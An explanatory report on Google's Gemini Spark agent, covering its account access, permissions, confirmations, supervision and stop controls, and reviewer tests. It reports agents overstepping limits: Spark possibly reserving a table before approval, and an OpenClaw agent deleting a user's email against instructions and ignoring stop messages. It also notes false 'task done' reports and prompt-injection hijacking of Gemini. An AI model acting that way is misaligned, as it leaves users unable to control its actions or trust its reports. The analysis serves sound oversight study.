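# Gemini Spark's access to personal accounts: oversight, privacy and security

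## What Gemini Spark is and which accounts it can reach

Gemini Spark is Google's AI agent for personal accounts. It reads and acts in a person's email, calendar, documents and signed-in websites, and it keeps working when their devices are off. Google announced it on 19 May 2026, during its I/O developer conference, in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Spark is part of the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant, which then had more than 900 million monthly users. In October, Google moved Spark into the app's main chat screen under the label "Task", and now calls it "Tasks in Gemini" on its product page, *Meet Tasks in Gemini*.

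An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a goal. An agent asked to arrange a business trip can look up the dates in the traveller's mail, compare flights, put the meetings in the calendar and draft the message to the hotel, whereas a chatbot would give advice and leave the booking to the traveller. At launch, Google said Gemini would go from answering questions to being "an active partner that does real work on your behalf".

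Spark runs on Google's servers, so a job continues after the user shuts the laptop or locks the phone. In its consumer announcement, Google called Spark "cloud-based" and named its Gemini 3.5 model and its "Antigravity harness" (the software that gives the model tools and carries out the steps it chooses), but said little else about how it works. The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) added that Spark runs on dedicated virtual machines (VMs) in Google Cloud. These are simulated computers that share hardware with others but stay separate from them. For the enterprise edition, Google calls the environment where tasks run the secure runtime.

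### Tasks, schedules and skills

Spark has three units of work, which Google defines on its help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*:

- A task is a goal that the user hands over whole. Google's example is "Plan and manage my business trip to London."
- A schedule starts a task automatically, at a set time or in response to an event. A user might ask for an update on AI news every day at 8 a.m., or for a new itinerary whenever a flight runs late.
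- A skill is a set of reusable instructions for how to do a job and which tools to use. With a "Travel Booking" skill and a "Gmail Writing" skill together, Spark could rebook a room and send the confirmation.

Spark differs most from a chatbot when it runs on a schedule, because nobody has to be present when the work begins. In one of Google's current examples, Gemini goes through the past week's email every Monday at 9 a.m., writes a recap and a to-do list, and blocks out time in the calendar. The user types the request once, and Gemini then keeps reading their private email and adding to their calendar every week until they pause the task.

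Events outside the user's accounts can also trigger a task. *Gemini Spark updates*, Google's post on the Mac release, says that Spark can watch blogs, news sites, social media, finance, shopping, weather and sports as well as the user's email, and can, for instance, send a financial report when a stock reaches a certain price. Up to 15 tasks can run at once, and a scheduled task that comes due while 15 are already running does not run.

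Users can write a skill, ask Gemini to write one, or import one as a file, and Google offers premade skills for download. Spark can also apply a skill without being asked when the skill fits the task. Besides typing a request, users can start a task by forwarding an email to Gemini, or set one up aloud in Gemini Live, the app's voice mode, as Google announced in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*.

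### What it can read and change in Google's services

A connected app is a service, from Google or another company, that the user has allowed Gemini to read from or act in. These connections are off by default, according to Google's current product page. In *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), marketing material for the Australian release, Google promised that Spark would link to Workspace, its suite of office tools, with "zero setup required". But according to the help page, Workspace must first be connected to Gemini Apps. The promise could still hold for users who had already linked Workspace for ordinary chats, but anyone else would need to connect it first.

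Google itemised what Spark can do once Workspace is connected in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, an earlier edition of the help page:

| Service | What Spark can read | What Spark can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Searches all threads, summarises conversations | Drafts, replies to and forwards email; applies labels |
| Calendar | Checks events, finds slots that suit everyone | Creates, moves and cancels events; changes locations; answers invitations |
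| Drive | Searches files, reads their contents and metadata, views recent documents | Renames and deletes files |
| Docs | Reads documents and comments | Creates and edits documents, adds images |
| Sheets | Reads spreadsheets and comments | Builds, formats and edits spreadsheets, including formulas |
| Slides | Reads presentations and comments | Generates presentations; edits, adds and removes slides; adds images |
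| Keep (notes) | Finds notes and lists | Creates private notes and lists |
| Tasks (reminders) | Finds reminders and tasks | Adds, updates and deletes them |

The Gmail row is the least complete. Google also advertises that Spark can archive newsletters, unsubscribe from mailing lists, sort incoming messages by priority and send email as well as draft it.

Google extended this list in steps, dated in its change log, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). On 29 June it added Keep and Tasks and let Spark read comments in Docs. On 14 July it let Spark edit private spreadsheets and presentations, as well as documents, spreadsheets and presentations that the user shares with other people. The agent that the first subscribers had in May could therefore do less with their files than the present one.

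Spark can reach more than Workspace. By October, Google also listed Contacts (including contact details from the user's signed-in devices), Google Photos, Gemini Notebook, YouTube, and a group of search services that includes Maps, Flights, Hotels and Finance. Spark also uses the user's location, past chats, and Personal Intelligence, a feature from January 2026 that lets Gemini use a person's Google apps to tailor its answers.

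Other people write much of what Spark reads in these places, such as incoming mail, shared documents and comments. That makes prompt injection possible, in which someone tries to make an AI system act against its user's wishes by planting instructions in content it reads.

### Outside apps, browsers and files on a Mac

Spark began working with outside services on 1 July, starting with Canva (graphic design), Instacart (groceries) and OpenTable (restaurant bookings). Dropbox and the property site Zillow followed on 7 July. Google says users can now link more than 50 outside apps. Gemini's catalogue includes the accounting program QuickBooks, the shop platform Shopify and the ride service Lyft, so Spark's access can extend to a small firm's financial records and customer data.

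Since 29 June, users have also been able to connect apps of their choice, including ones outside Google's catalogue. They do this by giving Gemini the web address of a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other software.

Many websites can't be linked to Gemini, and for these Spark uses one of two kinds of browser. The first, the local browser, is the user's own desktop Chrome. Google says Spark can use it to access every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in. With permission, Spark can also sign in to other sites using logins from Chrome's Password Manager. This gives Spark much wider access than connecting an app does. Spark could technically reach a bank or pharmacy site that the user never linked to Gemini if the user is signed in to it, although Google says Spark restricts its browsing to sites and actions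 relevant to the task.

Spark's remote browser runs on Google's computers and does not share the sign-ins of the user's Chrome. When a site asks for a login, Spark can use "Sign in with Google" if the site supports it and the user agrees. Otherwise, the task stops until the user takes over and signs in manually. The remote browser then saves the sign-in cookies, so a later session may start already signed in. Spark can use the local browser only while the user's computer is awake and Chrome is running. If the computer turns off during a task, Spark may continue in the remote browser. Spark can also run code on a remote computer, which saves files between sessions.

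On a Mac, Spark can work with files stored on the computer. The user links particular folders in the app's sidebar, according to MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026), and Google says Spark can access only files it has permission to use. It can sort the PDFs in a Downloads folder, or use figures from saved invoices to keep a budget spreadsheet in Workspace up to date. Since 14 July, users away from home have been able to send a request from their phone for Gemini to carry out on the Mac. Google's current desktop page, *Download Gemini for desktop*, lists local file work for macOS only, with more features to follow on Windows.

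### From leak to "Task"

Spark's forerunner, Gemini Agent, opened on the web on 18 November 2025 to US subscribers of AI Ultra, Google's top consumer plan, according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026). The experimental tool could browse the web and use Gmail and Calendar to complete multi-step tasks. Shortly before the I/O conference, reporters took apart a test version of Google's Android app and found the new name. 9to5Google's *‘Gemini Spark’ is Google’s upcoming AI agent in the Gemini app* (2026) showed "Gemini Spark" in place of "Gemini Agent", next to a warning that the agent might share information or make purchases without asking.

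After the announcement on 19 May, Google gave Spark to a group of trusted testers. 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US* reported that US Ultra subscribers got it as a beta the following week. Google had introduced a $100-a-month Ultra plan on the day of the announcement, which The Next Web described as a cut from $250.

On 17 June Google began offering Spark in most other countries where the Gemini app works, though not yet in several large markets such as India, Japan and Canada. The Mac version followed on 30 June. According to Google's change log, Ultra subscribers in the remaining markets got access from 14 July, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. US subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan got access from 16 July. Sharma (2026), in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, gave 24 July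 as the start of both steps. Google tends to release features gradually, which may explain the difference, but the log is the more direct record. Pro subscribers in Australia got access from 29 July. On 2 August Belfiore (2026), in *Gemini Spark*, reported for the French site Clubic that Spark had arrived in Chrome and was available in 160 countries, but not in France.

Spark had its own tab until the October redesign. Li (2026), in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*, described two buttons just above the box where users type, "Chat" and "Task", the second of which is Spark. The agent, which can access private mail, at first required a subscription of $100 a month or more. Google now offers Tasks free to adults in the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and Korea, and to Pro and Ultra subscribers in some other countries.

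Spark started on Gemini 3.5, but it is less clear which model it uses now. Google has since added newer models to the Gemini app, most recently Gemini 4 Argon, which Li (2026) reported on 13 October in *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon to AI Pro and AI Ultra*. Google does not name a model on its product page for Tasks.

### "Under your direction" and "minimal oversight"

Google typically describes Spark as working "under your direction". According to the launch announcement, this means that users decide whether to turn Spark on and which apps it connects to, and that Spark "is designed to ask you first" before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending email. In this step, called a confirmation, Spark shows the planned action and waits for approval. On its help page, Google also asks for supervision, which means that the user watches, corrects and stops a task while it runs.

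A second phrase, "minimal oversight", has been used repeatedly to describe Spark since the launch. It is absent from Google's announcement, help page and release notes on Spark. It appears to be TechCrunch's paraphrase of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rather than a company promise. The Next Web quoted Pichai directly describing Spark in blander terms, as a "personal AI agent that helps you navigate your digital life".

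Still, the paraphrase is close to some of Google's own language. In its note on the Mac release, Google wrote that Spark works "autonomously and under your direction". Both can be true because a user can direct a job without watching it. For example, someone who sets up the Monday email recap has directed Spark but may never watch it run.

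## Permissions and confirmations: what Spark must ask before acting

Users consent to Spark's work through standing permissions and confirmations. A standing permission opens an account, an app or a browser to Spark until the user withdraws it. A confirmation covers one action or, for web browsing, one task. For example, a user who connects Gmail gives a standing permission, so Spark can search the mailbox whenever a task requires it. Sending a message should need a confirmation each time.

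Most of Spark's reading requires only standing permission. Google's published list of actions that need confirmation includes sending, changing, buying, submitting and signing in, but not opening an email or a file.

### Standing permissions

Users grant Spark its broadest standing permission by turning it on, and they extend that permission by connecting apps. Chrome separately asks the user for permission to connect the first time Spark needs to browse on a device, according to Google's help page.

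Some of these permissions are broad. Google treats all of Workspace as one connected app, for example, so a user who connects it for help with email seems to give Spark access to their stored files as well.

Spark may also ask for more access in the middle of a task. *Gemini’s new AI agent is about as good as Google’s demo* (Peters, 2026), a review for The Verge, describes asking Spark to put birthday reminders in a calendar, draft an email to the family and write a preschool checklist. Spark requested access to Peters's contacts, and Peters declined. About four minutes later the job was done, and the draft contained the email addresses of almost all of Peters's immediate family. Peters does not say where Spark found them, but old emails are a likely source. If so, declining access to the contacts did not keep the addresses from Spark, because it could already read them in the emails.

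Users can disconnect an app in Gemini's settings, switch off Spark's browsing on a particular device, or turn Spark off entirely. Turning Spark off pauses tasks and schedules without deleting them, and Gemini resumes them automatically if the user turns Spark back on. Someone who returns after a few months could therefore restart a weekly job they had forgotten about.

### Actions that need a confirmation

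The table below combines the October edition of the help page with the August edition, in which Google set out the rules for Workspace files.

| Action | What should happen first | Who completes the action |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | The user reviews and confirms | Spark |
| Changing the user's data | The user reviews and confirms, with at least one exception | Spark |
| Submitting a web form | The user reviews and confirms | Spark |
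| Making a purchase | The user reviews and confirms | Spark or the user |
| Editing a shared document, spreadsheet or presentation | The user reviews and confirms the planned edits | Spark |
| Starting a task that involves web browsing | The user reviews and confirms the plan | Spark |
| Using "Sign in with Google" on a website | The user confirms | Spark |
| Entering a password or payment details | Spark may ask the user to take control of the browser | The user |

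The exception is in Google Tasks, the reminder service. Google warns that Gemini can make bulk changes to private reminders without asking for confirmation, and advises users to check their requests before submitting them. Because Spark can delete reminders as well as add them, a badly worded request could empty a list before the user notices.

In the last row, Spark hands the work to the user instead of asking for approval. In this step, which Google calls "take control", the user types the password or card number into the web page, then returns the browser to Gemini. Google tells users not to enter such details in the task's chat thread. With the user's standing permission, Spark can sign in from the local browser with saved logins, which can replace this step for some passwords.

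Over time, Google has let Spark take some actions that it previously left to the user. The August version of the help page did not include "Sign in with Google" in its list of actions Spark could take after a confirmation. By October, Spark could use it after a confirmation.

Payments have changed in a similar way. When Google linked Spark to Chrome on 30 July, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) said that Spark would keep users involved in sensitive actions such as payments "by handing the task back to you". On 17 November, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced new features for Tasks, starting in the United States. They include card payments through Visa and Mastercard, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026).

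*Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026) reports that Gemini can now also phone businesses and make appointments for the user. The October help page predates this feature. Its rule about "sending communications" could cover phone calls, but while the user can read a whole email before approving it, they can't know in advance what Gemini will say on a call, because that depends on what the business asks.

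Google also uses "confirmation" to mean a notice that Spark has already acted, when it is too late for the user to refuse. To undo something Spark did in Workspace, users must click the link in "Spark's confirmation" and make the correction themselves.

### "Designed to ask"

Google words most of these rules cautiously. On the help page, it writes that Gemini is "designed to ask" for the user's approval before it carries out "certain actions". "Designed to" describes Google's intention and doesn't guarantee that Spark will always ask. Google also gives examples of "certain actions" instead of a full list, so it is unclear whether the rule on "modifying your data" covers some tasks Spark can do, such as archiving newsletters and unsubscribing from mailing lists.

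Google wrote two of the rules more firmly. Spark "will ask for confirmation first" for every task that involves web browsing, and users will "need to review and confirm" edits to shared files. This may be because ordinary software can enforce both rules. It can detect that a browser is about to open, or that other people have access to a document, without judging how serious the action is.

Peters's review suggests that Spark does not ask about every change to a user's data. Spark added monthly events to the calendar, and the only interruption Peters mentioned was the request for contacts. The review dates from Spark's first weeks, and Google may have tightened the rule since. Google may also treat a direct instruction to add an event as sufficient approval.

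Google's launch promise that Spark is "designed to ask you first" before high-stakes actions has the same hedge. Google repeated the promise in July for the Australian release. Some of the press turned this into a guarantee. Brown (2026), in *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*, told GB News readers that Spark would "never" take such actions without checking first. The same article quotes Google's post on X, which has the weaker "designed to check with you before taking major actions".

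That line was also at the top of Spark's website when Peters reviewed it. It is not on the current product page for Tasks, where Google says instead that Gemini can take action in connected apps "with your permission". This could mean that the user approves each action, or only that the user gives standing permission by connecting the app.

Google says on the help page that its safeguards "do not guarantee protection against all risks" and do not replace the user's active supervision. It also advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, partly because a user who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake.

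### The leaked warning

Google had drafted a blunter warning before the launch. Two outlets published it on 14 May, five days before the announcement. 9to5Google found it in the test version of Google's Android app, while TestingCatalog's *Google prepares Gemini Spark AI Agent ahead of I/O launch* (2026) reproduced a hidden welcome screen from the web version of Gemini. Android Authority's *Google’s upcoming 'Gemini Spark' could soon book your flights* (2026) credited the discovery of that screen to an X user called Fandu, who had posted about it the same day. The screen therefore probably became public through Fandu, but the dates do not show whether Fandu's post or 9to5Google's article came first.

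In both versions of the warning, Google wrote that Spark was designed to ask for permission before sensitive actions but "may do things like share your info or make purchases without asking". The company also told users to supervise Spark and not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial help.

Android Authority took this to mean that Spark could buy things without confirmation "in some situations". By the next day, the OECD's AI incident monitor had an entry on the leak, *Google's Gemini Spark Leak Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026). The AI-written entry described possible privacy violations and noted that no harm had yet occurred.

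In the warning, Google first states the intended behaviour, which is that Spark asks before acting, and then gives an exception. The most natural reading is that Google expected this safeguard to fail sometimes and wanted users to know that before they began. The warning does not show that Google planned to let Spark shop without approval.

The help page still has only part of the text. The passage on data sharing is almost unchanged: Spark "will share necessary info with third parties", which could include the user's name, contact information, files, preferences and sensitive information. The statement about purchases is missing from both the August and October editions, and 9to5Google did not mention it in its guide to the released product. It may remain on the welcome screen for new users, which the guide did not reproduce.

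Google now lists purchases among the actions that Spark is designed to confirm, and says separately that its safeguards can fail. Together, these statements still allow for a purchase without approval. The leaked screen gave this as an example, but readers of the help page have to infer it.

### Does a confirmation keep the user in charge?

The case for confirmations is simple. If Spark asks before every serious action, the user decides on every serious action, however much work Spark does alone in between. For this to hold, four things must be true:

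- Spark recognises that the action is serious.
- The request describes the action truthfully.
- The user reads the request and understands it.
- No harm happens before the request appears.

Flat-hunting is a good test because Google suggests using Spark for it. Coimbra and Dsilva propose having Spark schedule viewings of apartments the user has saved, and *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of contacting landlords.

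Suppose a landlord emails a prospective tenant to ask when she can view a flat and whether the rent of $2,000 a month suits her. She asks Spark to reply. Spark finds a free evening in her calendar and a private spreadsheet in Drive where she worked out that she could pay at most $2,400. It drafts a reply that proposes Thursday at six and says the rent is well below her $2,400 limit. She would never have told the landlord this, because it invites a higher price.

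The example is invented, but Spark has the abilities it requires. Peters asked Spark to draft an email to his wife with the family's average monthly grocery spending. Spark found the right spreadsheet, although its file name did not contain the word "budget". It then calculated the average and put it in the draft. Peters had asked for that figure, so his test does not show how often Spark includes private details that nobody requested.

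#### Recognising a serious action

Spark will probably ask before sending the landlord's email, because sending email is one of Google's two examples of a high-stakes action and is on the help page's list. If Google has tied the confirmation to Gmail's send function, Spark will ask every time, even when the message looks harmless.

Deciding when to ask is harder on the web, because websites have no common "send" function. If the landlord used a contact form, Spark would have to work out from the page whether a button submits the form or only opens the next step. Google does not explain on its help page whether fixed rules or the model's own judgement triggers a confirmation. If it is the model's judgement, Spark could misread a page and therefore fail to ask.

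A second difficulty is that Google's rules single out kinds of action, such as sending. The tenant wants Spark to send a reply, and the only problem with the reply is that it includes a figure from a private file. Nothing on Google's list would make Spark ask specifically about that figure, so the confirmation will protect her only if she spots it herself.

#### Describing it truthfully

An email is the easiest action to describe because Spark can show the exact words it will send. Google does not say on the help page that Spark always shows the full text. A summary such as "Reply to the landlord and propose a viewing on Thursday" would be accurate but still hide any problem in the email's text.

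Even the full draft would not show the tenant where the figure came from. The side panel next to the task lists the files Spark has read, and her spreadsheet should be there. To trace the figure, she would have to open the panel, notice the file and connect it to one sentence in the email.

For browsing tasks, Spark asks for approval after choosing which sites to use but before working through them. Google tells users to check that the plan reflects their request and personal information correctly, and warns that Spark may share this information with the sites. The user must therefore approve the plan without knowing everything the sites will ask for, such as the questions on later pages of a rental site. Spark should ask again before it submits a form.

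An attacker who took control of Spark could also make it write a misleading confirmation request as easily as a misleading email. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that the security company SafeBreach found hackers could take over Google's Gemini assistant. Software outside the model can reduce the risk of a misleading request by showing the actual recipient and text instead of the model's account of them.

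#### Reading and understanding it

People who approve many similar requests may start to accept them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Spark's rules could produce many requests, because each browsing task brings at least one, each email and each edit to a shared file should bring another, and many tasks can run at once. If the tenant has already approved a dozen replies to landlords that week, she may only glance at the thirteenth.

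We have little evidence on how Spark's users handle its requests for approval. Neither the help page nor Google's change log includes figures on how often people approve a request or how long they spend on it. Peters, reviewing the new product after about a week, reported the opposite of fatigue: "I found myself constantly watching it or checking the notifications". Someone in their sixth month may pay less attention. Peters also doubted the value of an assistant that needs so much watching, and that may be why some users might stop watching it.

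A high approval rate alone would not prove fatigue, because most requests may deserve approval. A better test would mix ordinary requests with a few faulty ones, such as an email containing a private figure, and measure how often users catch the faulty ones.

Coding agents often ask programmers before they run a command, but findings from those agents would apply to Spark only in part. A programmer usually sits at the screen, knows the subject, and can often restore an earlier version of the code. Spark's user may get the request on a phone while doing something else, and cannot take back information sent in an email once the recipient has read it.

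On 13 July, according to its change log, Google added more detail to the notifications that Spark sends when it needs input. It also stopped sending them to the phone when the user already has the task open on the web. Both changes should make the requests somewhat easier to deal with, although the log has no information on whether users now make better decisions.

Reading the request is also not enough if the mistake is hard to see. In one of Peters's tests, Spark drafted an email about a block party that mentioned a nonexistent shared sign-up sheet. In another, it linked to a trailer instead of the television episode Peters had asked for. Both drafts looked fine, and to find the errors a user had to know that the sheet didn't exist or click on the link. The tenant has an easier job, since she knows her own limit and only has to notice it.

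#### Harm before the request

By the time Spark asks the tenant to approve the email, it has already read her spreadsheet. Spark did not ask for confirmation before reading it, because she had allowed this when she connected Workspace. But the draft is still in her own account, so she can still keep the information from the landlord by refusing to send the email or deleting the sentence.

She would have less protection on a rental website. Google warns that Gemini can share information from connected apps with websites while it browses. Spark might enter $2,400 as the maximum price in a search for flats, which would give the site her limit before Spark reached any application form. It is unclear whether Google counts a search box as a web form that needs a confirmation. If it does not, her only chance to object would have been when she approved the browsing plan.

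Confirmations therefore protect the tenant best when she can see exactly what Spark will do and nothing has yet left her account. An email meets both conditions if Spark shows her the full text. The check would be more reliable if she asked Spark only for a draft, then read and sent it herself in Gmail. Keeping the spreadsheet out of Spark's reach would protect her most, but this may be difficult while Gmail and Drive share a connection.

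## Supervising tasks that run in the background

In a launch post quoted by Gizmodo, Google promised that Spark "works autonomously in the background, even if your phone and laptop are turned off". On its help page, Google tells users that their "active supervision is the most important way to protect against risk", but they cannot actively supervise a task while their phone and laptop are off.

Google also lists situations in which users should be "extra watchful", including important tasks, websites where the user is signed in to something sensitive, anything where a mistake could be a problem, and any use of connected apps such as Workspace. The last item covers most of what people would want Spark for, since its main attraction is that it works in Gmail, Calendar and Docs.

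Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. It says this in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for the Chrome feature through which Spark uses the local browser.

### The credit card statement

The first use Google suggested for Spark at launch was the recurring task of checking monthly credit card statements to flag new or hidden subscription fees. On the current product page, Google still suggests having Gemini look for recurring expenses the user no longer needs.

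On the help page, Google advises people to avoid scheduling tasks that use information they find sensitive. Most people would probably consider a card statement sensitive because it reveals so much about their lives.

Google's best reply is that reading a statement and flagging a fee is low-risk. The user is no worse off if Spark misses a fee, and loses only a minute if it flags a legitimate one. Anything more serious, such as writing to the card company, should wait for the user's approval. Google also lets users decide what they find sensitive, so a person who is comfortable with the monthly scan isn't ignoring the advice.

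This is a good defence of the task as Google describes it, but it assumes that the user keeps reading the statements too. Someone who gets a tidy report every month may stop reading them, and a fee that Spark misses could then go unnoticed for longer than it would have without Spark. The defence also addresses only actions, but Google's advice covers the use of sensitive information as well, which approvals do little to control.

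How much the user can supervise may depend on where the card statement is. If it arrives by email, Spark can read it under the standing permission for Workspace. If it is on the card company's website, Spark should ask before it starts browsing, and Google says that Gemini in Chrome "aims to ask" before it opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. The same monthly job could therefore run unnoticed when the statement is emailed but wait for the user's answer when it is on the website. Google does not explain whether approving a scheduled browsing task once also covers later runs.

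Another of Google's launch examples is harder to defend. Spark would check the inbox for news from the children's school, pick out the deadlines and send a daily digest to the user and their partner. If the digest goes out by email and Spark asks each time, as it is designed to, the user has to approve a message every day before their partner can see it. If Spark does not ask, it sends out the contents of private mail unreviewed, and any wrong deadline reaches both parents at once. Asking is safer, but it means Spark can't finish the task while the user is busy.

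### Watching and correcting a task

To watch a task, the user opens its thread, which is the conversation in which they assigned the job, and then the work panel beside it. In the August edition of the help page, Google describes four parts of this panel:

- "Progress" lists the steps that Spark has completed, the one it is working on and the ones it plans to take.
- "Files" lists the files that Spark has read or updated. Clicking on one opens it.
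- "Schedules" has controls to pause and resume any schedule that belongs to the thread.
- "Skills and apps" includes a link to the remote browser, where the user can watch Spark use a website.

The planned steps are probably the most useful part, because a user who reads them can catch a mistake before Spark makes it and correct the plan by typing new instructions in the thread. The file list is a weaker check. It can show that Spark opened a spreadsheet, but Google does not describe any record of what Spark took from it.

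Google gives these steps only for the web and Mac apps, although Spark also works in the phone app. A person who is away while a task runs will often have only a phone. Li reported that Google revamped Gemini's settings in the October redesign, so some of the buttons may have moved since August.

A user can also take over the browser. They open the remote browser from the work panel, click "Take over task", do the step themselves and then click "Go back to Gemini". In the local browser, an icon marks the tab that Gemini is using, and a notice appears at the top of Chrome when Gemini needs help. The user goes to that tab, takes over in the same way, and clicks "Resume" or "Give back task" when finished. Google marks the sites that Gemini visited with an icon in Chrome's history, so users can check them afterwards.

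Schedules have their own page, which helps people who can't find the thread where they set one up. According to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, users can change a schedule's time and instructions there directly. If an event starts the schedule, such as a delayed flight, they have to ask Gemini to change the trigger, so the correction depends on the model interpreting the request correctly.

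This kind of supervision works best for one task at a time. Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once, and a user who spends one minute on each panel would need 15 minutes to check them all. A short task could start, go wrong and finish between two checks.

### Stopping and undoing

Spark has several controls that sound like an off switch, and they do different things. The table follows the August help page.

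| What the user does | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "Stop" in Chrome's Gemini side panel | Web browsing | The task, in the remote browser or with another tool |
| Clicks "Stop" in Spark's text box | The whole task | Other tasks and schedules |
| Takes over the browser | Gemini's control of that browser | The task, once the user hands the browser back |
| Pauses a schedule | Future runs | Other schedules |
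| Turns Spark off | All tasks and schedules | All of them, once the user turns Spark back on |
| Cancels the subscription that includes Spark | Schedules and skills | Tasks already in progress, which run to the end |

The behavior in the first row is the most likely to surprise users. Suppose a user sees Spark filling in the wrong form in Chrome and clicks "Stop". Google says that Gemini then "tries to figure out the next steps to continue your task". It may move to the remote browser, try a different tool or give up. Spark treats the click as losing access to the browser, when the user probably meant to end the task.

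Google says that the same "Stop" button does end a task that the user started in Chrome itself, as does closing the tab. A person who learned to use auto browse first could reasonably expect the same from Spark.

Being offline is a more basic problem, because an instruction to stop has to reach Google's servers over the internet. Google warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, they "may not be able to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action". On a long flight without internet access, for example, a user couldn't stop a bad task or see that it had started. Spark should still hold back any action that needs approval, so the risk comes mainly from actions that don't need it and from cases where Spark fails to ask.

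Google also says on the same page that schedules will not run "if your device is off". Read literally, this contradicts both the warning about offline users and the promise at the launch. It may refer only to schedules that need the user's own Chrome or the files on their Mac, but Google doesn't say so. A user who takes it literally might shut a laptop believing this would stop everything.

Stopping a task does not reverse the steps Spark has already completed. In Workspace, the user has to undo them by hand. This is easy enough if Spark moved a meeting to the wrong hour and the user notices before it starts. Correcting the labels on a hundred emails is slow, and the user cannot take back a message that someone has already read.

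### How small errors add up

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail often if its tasks are long or frequent. The two examples below use invented error rates and assume that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another.

Suppose planning a trip takes 50 steps, each step has a 99% chance of going right, and any wrong step spoils the result. The chance that all 50 go right is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%, so roughly two trips in five would have something wrong with them.

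A task that runs once a day with a 0.5% chance of error each time has about an 84% chance of going wrong at least once in a year, because the chance of 365 runs without an error is 0.995 to the power of 365, or about 16%. A monthly task with the same error rate, like the card-statement scan, has only about a 6% chance, which is another point in favour of Google's example.

Checking changes these figures a great deal. If someone or something catches a share of the errors and fixes them in time, the results are as follows:

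| | No checking | Half of errors fixed | 90% of errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 steps end up right | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| The daily schedule has at least one unfixed error in a year | 84% | 60% | 17% |

It could help even more if Spark corrected its own errors. If it detected every failed step and retried it once, with the same 99% chance of success, the 50-step task would succeed about 99.5% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because a model that misread an email may well misread it again when it checks its own work.

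Real errors are often correlated. If a card company changes the layout of its statements, Spark might misread every one from then on. At the same average error rate, correlated errors produce more years with no errors and a few years with many. A repeated error is easier to find, because a user could spot it in any affected report, but Spark will keep making it until somebody checks.

The number of tasks matters too. Google allows Pro subscribers up to 20 multi-step auto browse requests a day and Ultra subscribers up to 200. At an error rate of 0.5%, someone who used all 200 would average about one error a day. Few people will come near that limit, but a user with ten tasks scheduled daily should expect around 18 errors a year at the same rate. Whether that is tolerable depends on the errors, since one email to the wrong client might do more harm than 18 clumsy news summaries.

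### What reviewers saw

Published tests of Spark are too small to yield an error rate, but they show the kinds of things it gets right and wrong. In Peters's review for The Verge, for example, Spark found a budget spreadsheet but invented a sign-up sheet.

In August, TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome and it's the perfect AI* described three browser tasks. In one, Spark compared prices for a 65-inch television at four retailers, looked for discount codes, put the best offer in the basket and stopped before paying. In another, it used saved contact details to fill in a library card application for the reviewer's child and stopped at the final page without submitting it. Both times, Spark paused where Google says it should.

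It is less clear whether Spark waited for approval in the third job, planning a day out for two adults and two toddlers. Spark checked opening hours and travel times and built a schedule. TechRadar writes that Spark then found a restaurant "and reserved it", prepared the museum tickets, and asked for approval of the bookings. Either the wording is imprecise or Spark booked the table before the reviewer agreed. A restaurant table is easy to cancel, but a user who was not watching would learn about this kind of step too late.

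TechRadar concluded that Spark "won't spend your money without asking first", but a single test involving one television is weak evidence for that. An agent that failed to ask once in every hundred purchases would pass a single test 99% of the time, and it would take about 300 clean tests to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. Google's help page for auto browse lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the mistakes that Gemini in Chrome might make. It also lists reporting that a task is done when it isn't, which would mislead anyone who supervises by reading the final message.

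Singh (2026) used Spark more extensively for Android Authority's *Gemini Spark is almost a dream AI assistant* and compared it with Perplexity Computer, a rival agent. Singh's best result was a complaint to Amazon about a defective mattress. Given only the product's name, Spark found the order in Gmail, looked up a customer support address and drafted the email. Singh only had to read the draft quickly and click "send", and estimated that the job would have taken at least 15 minutes by hand.

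Spark also checks its own work before it delivers a result, but Singh was less impressed with this. A few defects got through, and to fix them Singh had to check what Spark had done in a different Google app and then go back and forth with it. Singh found Perplexity's self-checking far more robust and attributed part of the difference to the model, since Spark was then running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's lighter "Flash" line. Singh gives no count of tasks or errors, and Spark may do better on a newer model. Singh's experience is still a reason not to rely on the favourable recovery figures above, which apply only if the agent notices its own failures.

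These reviewers were also unusually good supervisors because they were curious about a new product and looking for faults. Singh writes that Spark is "supposed to work in the background", but found it too interesting not to watch. Most of the jobs they describe were single tasks whose results they inspected straight away. That is a different test from supervising a schedule in its eighth month by glancing at notifications, which matters most for an agent sold on working unattended.

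### The OpenClaw inbox

A case from February 2026 shows that supervision can fail even when the user is watching. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and that, according to Gizmodo, started the craze for personal AI agents. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how her OpenClaw agent began deleting email from her inbox, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. She messaged it from her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down.

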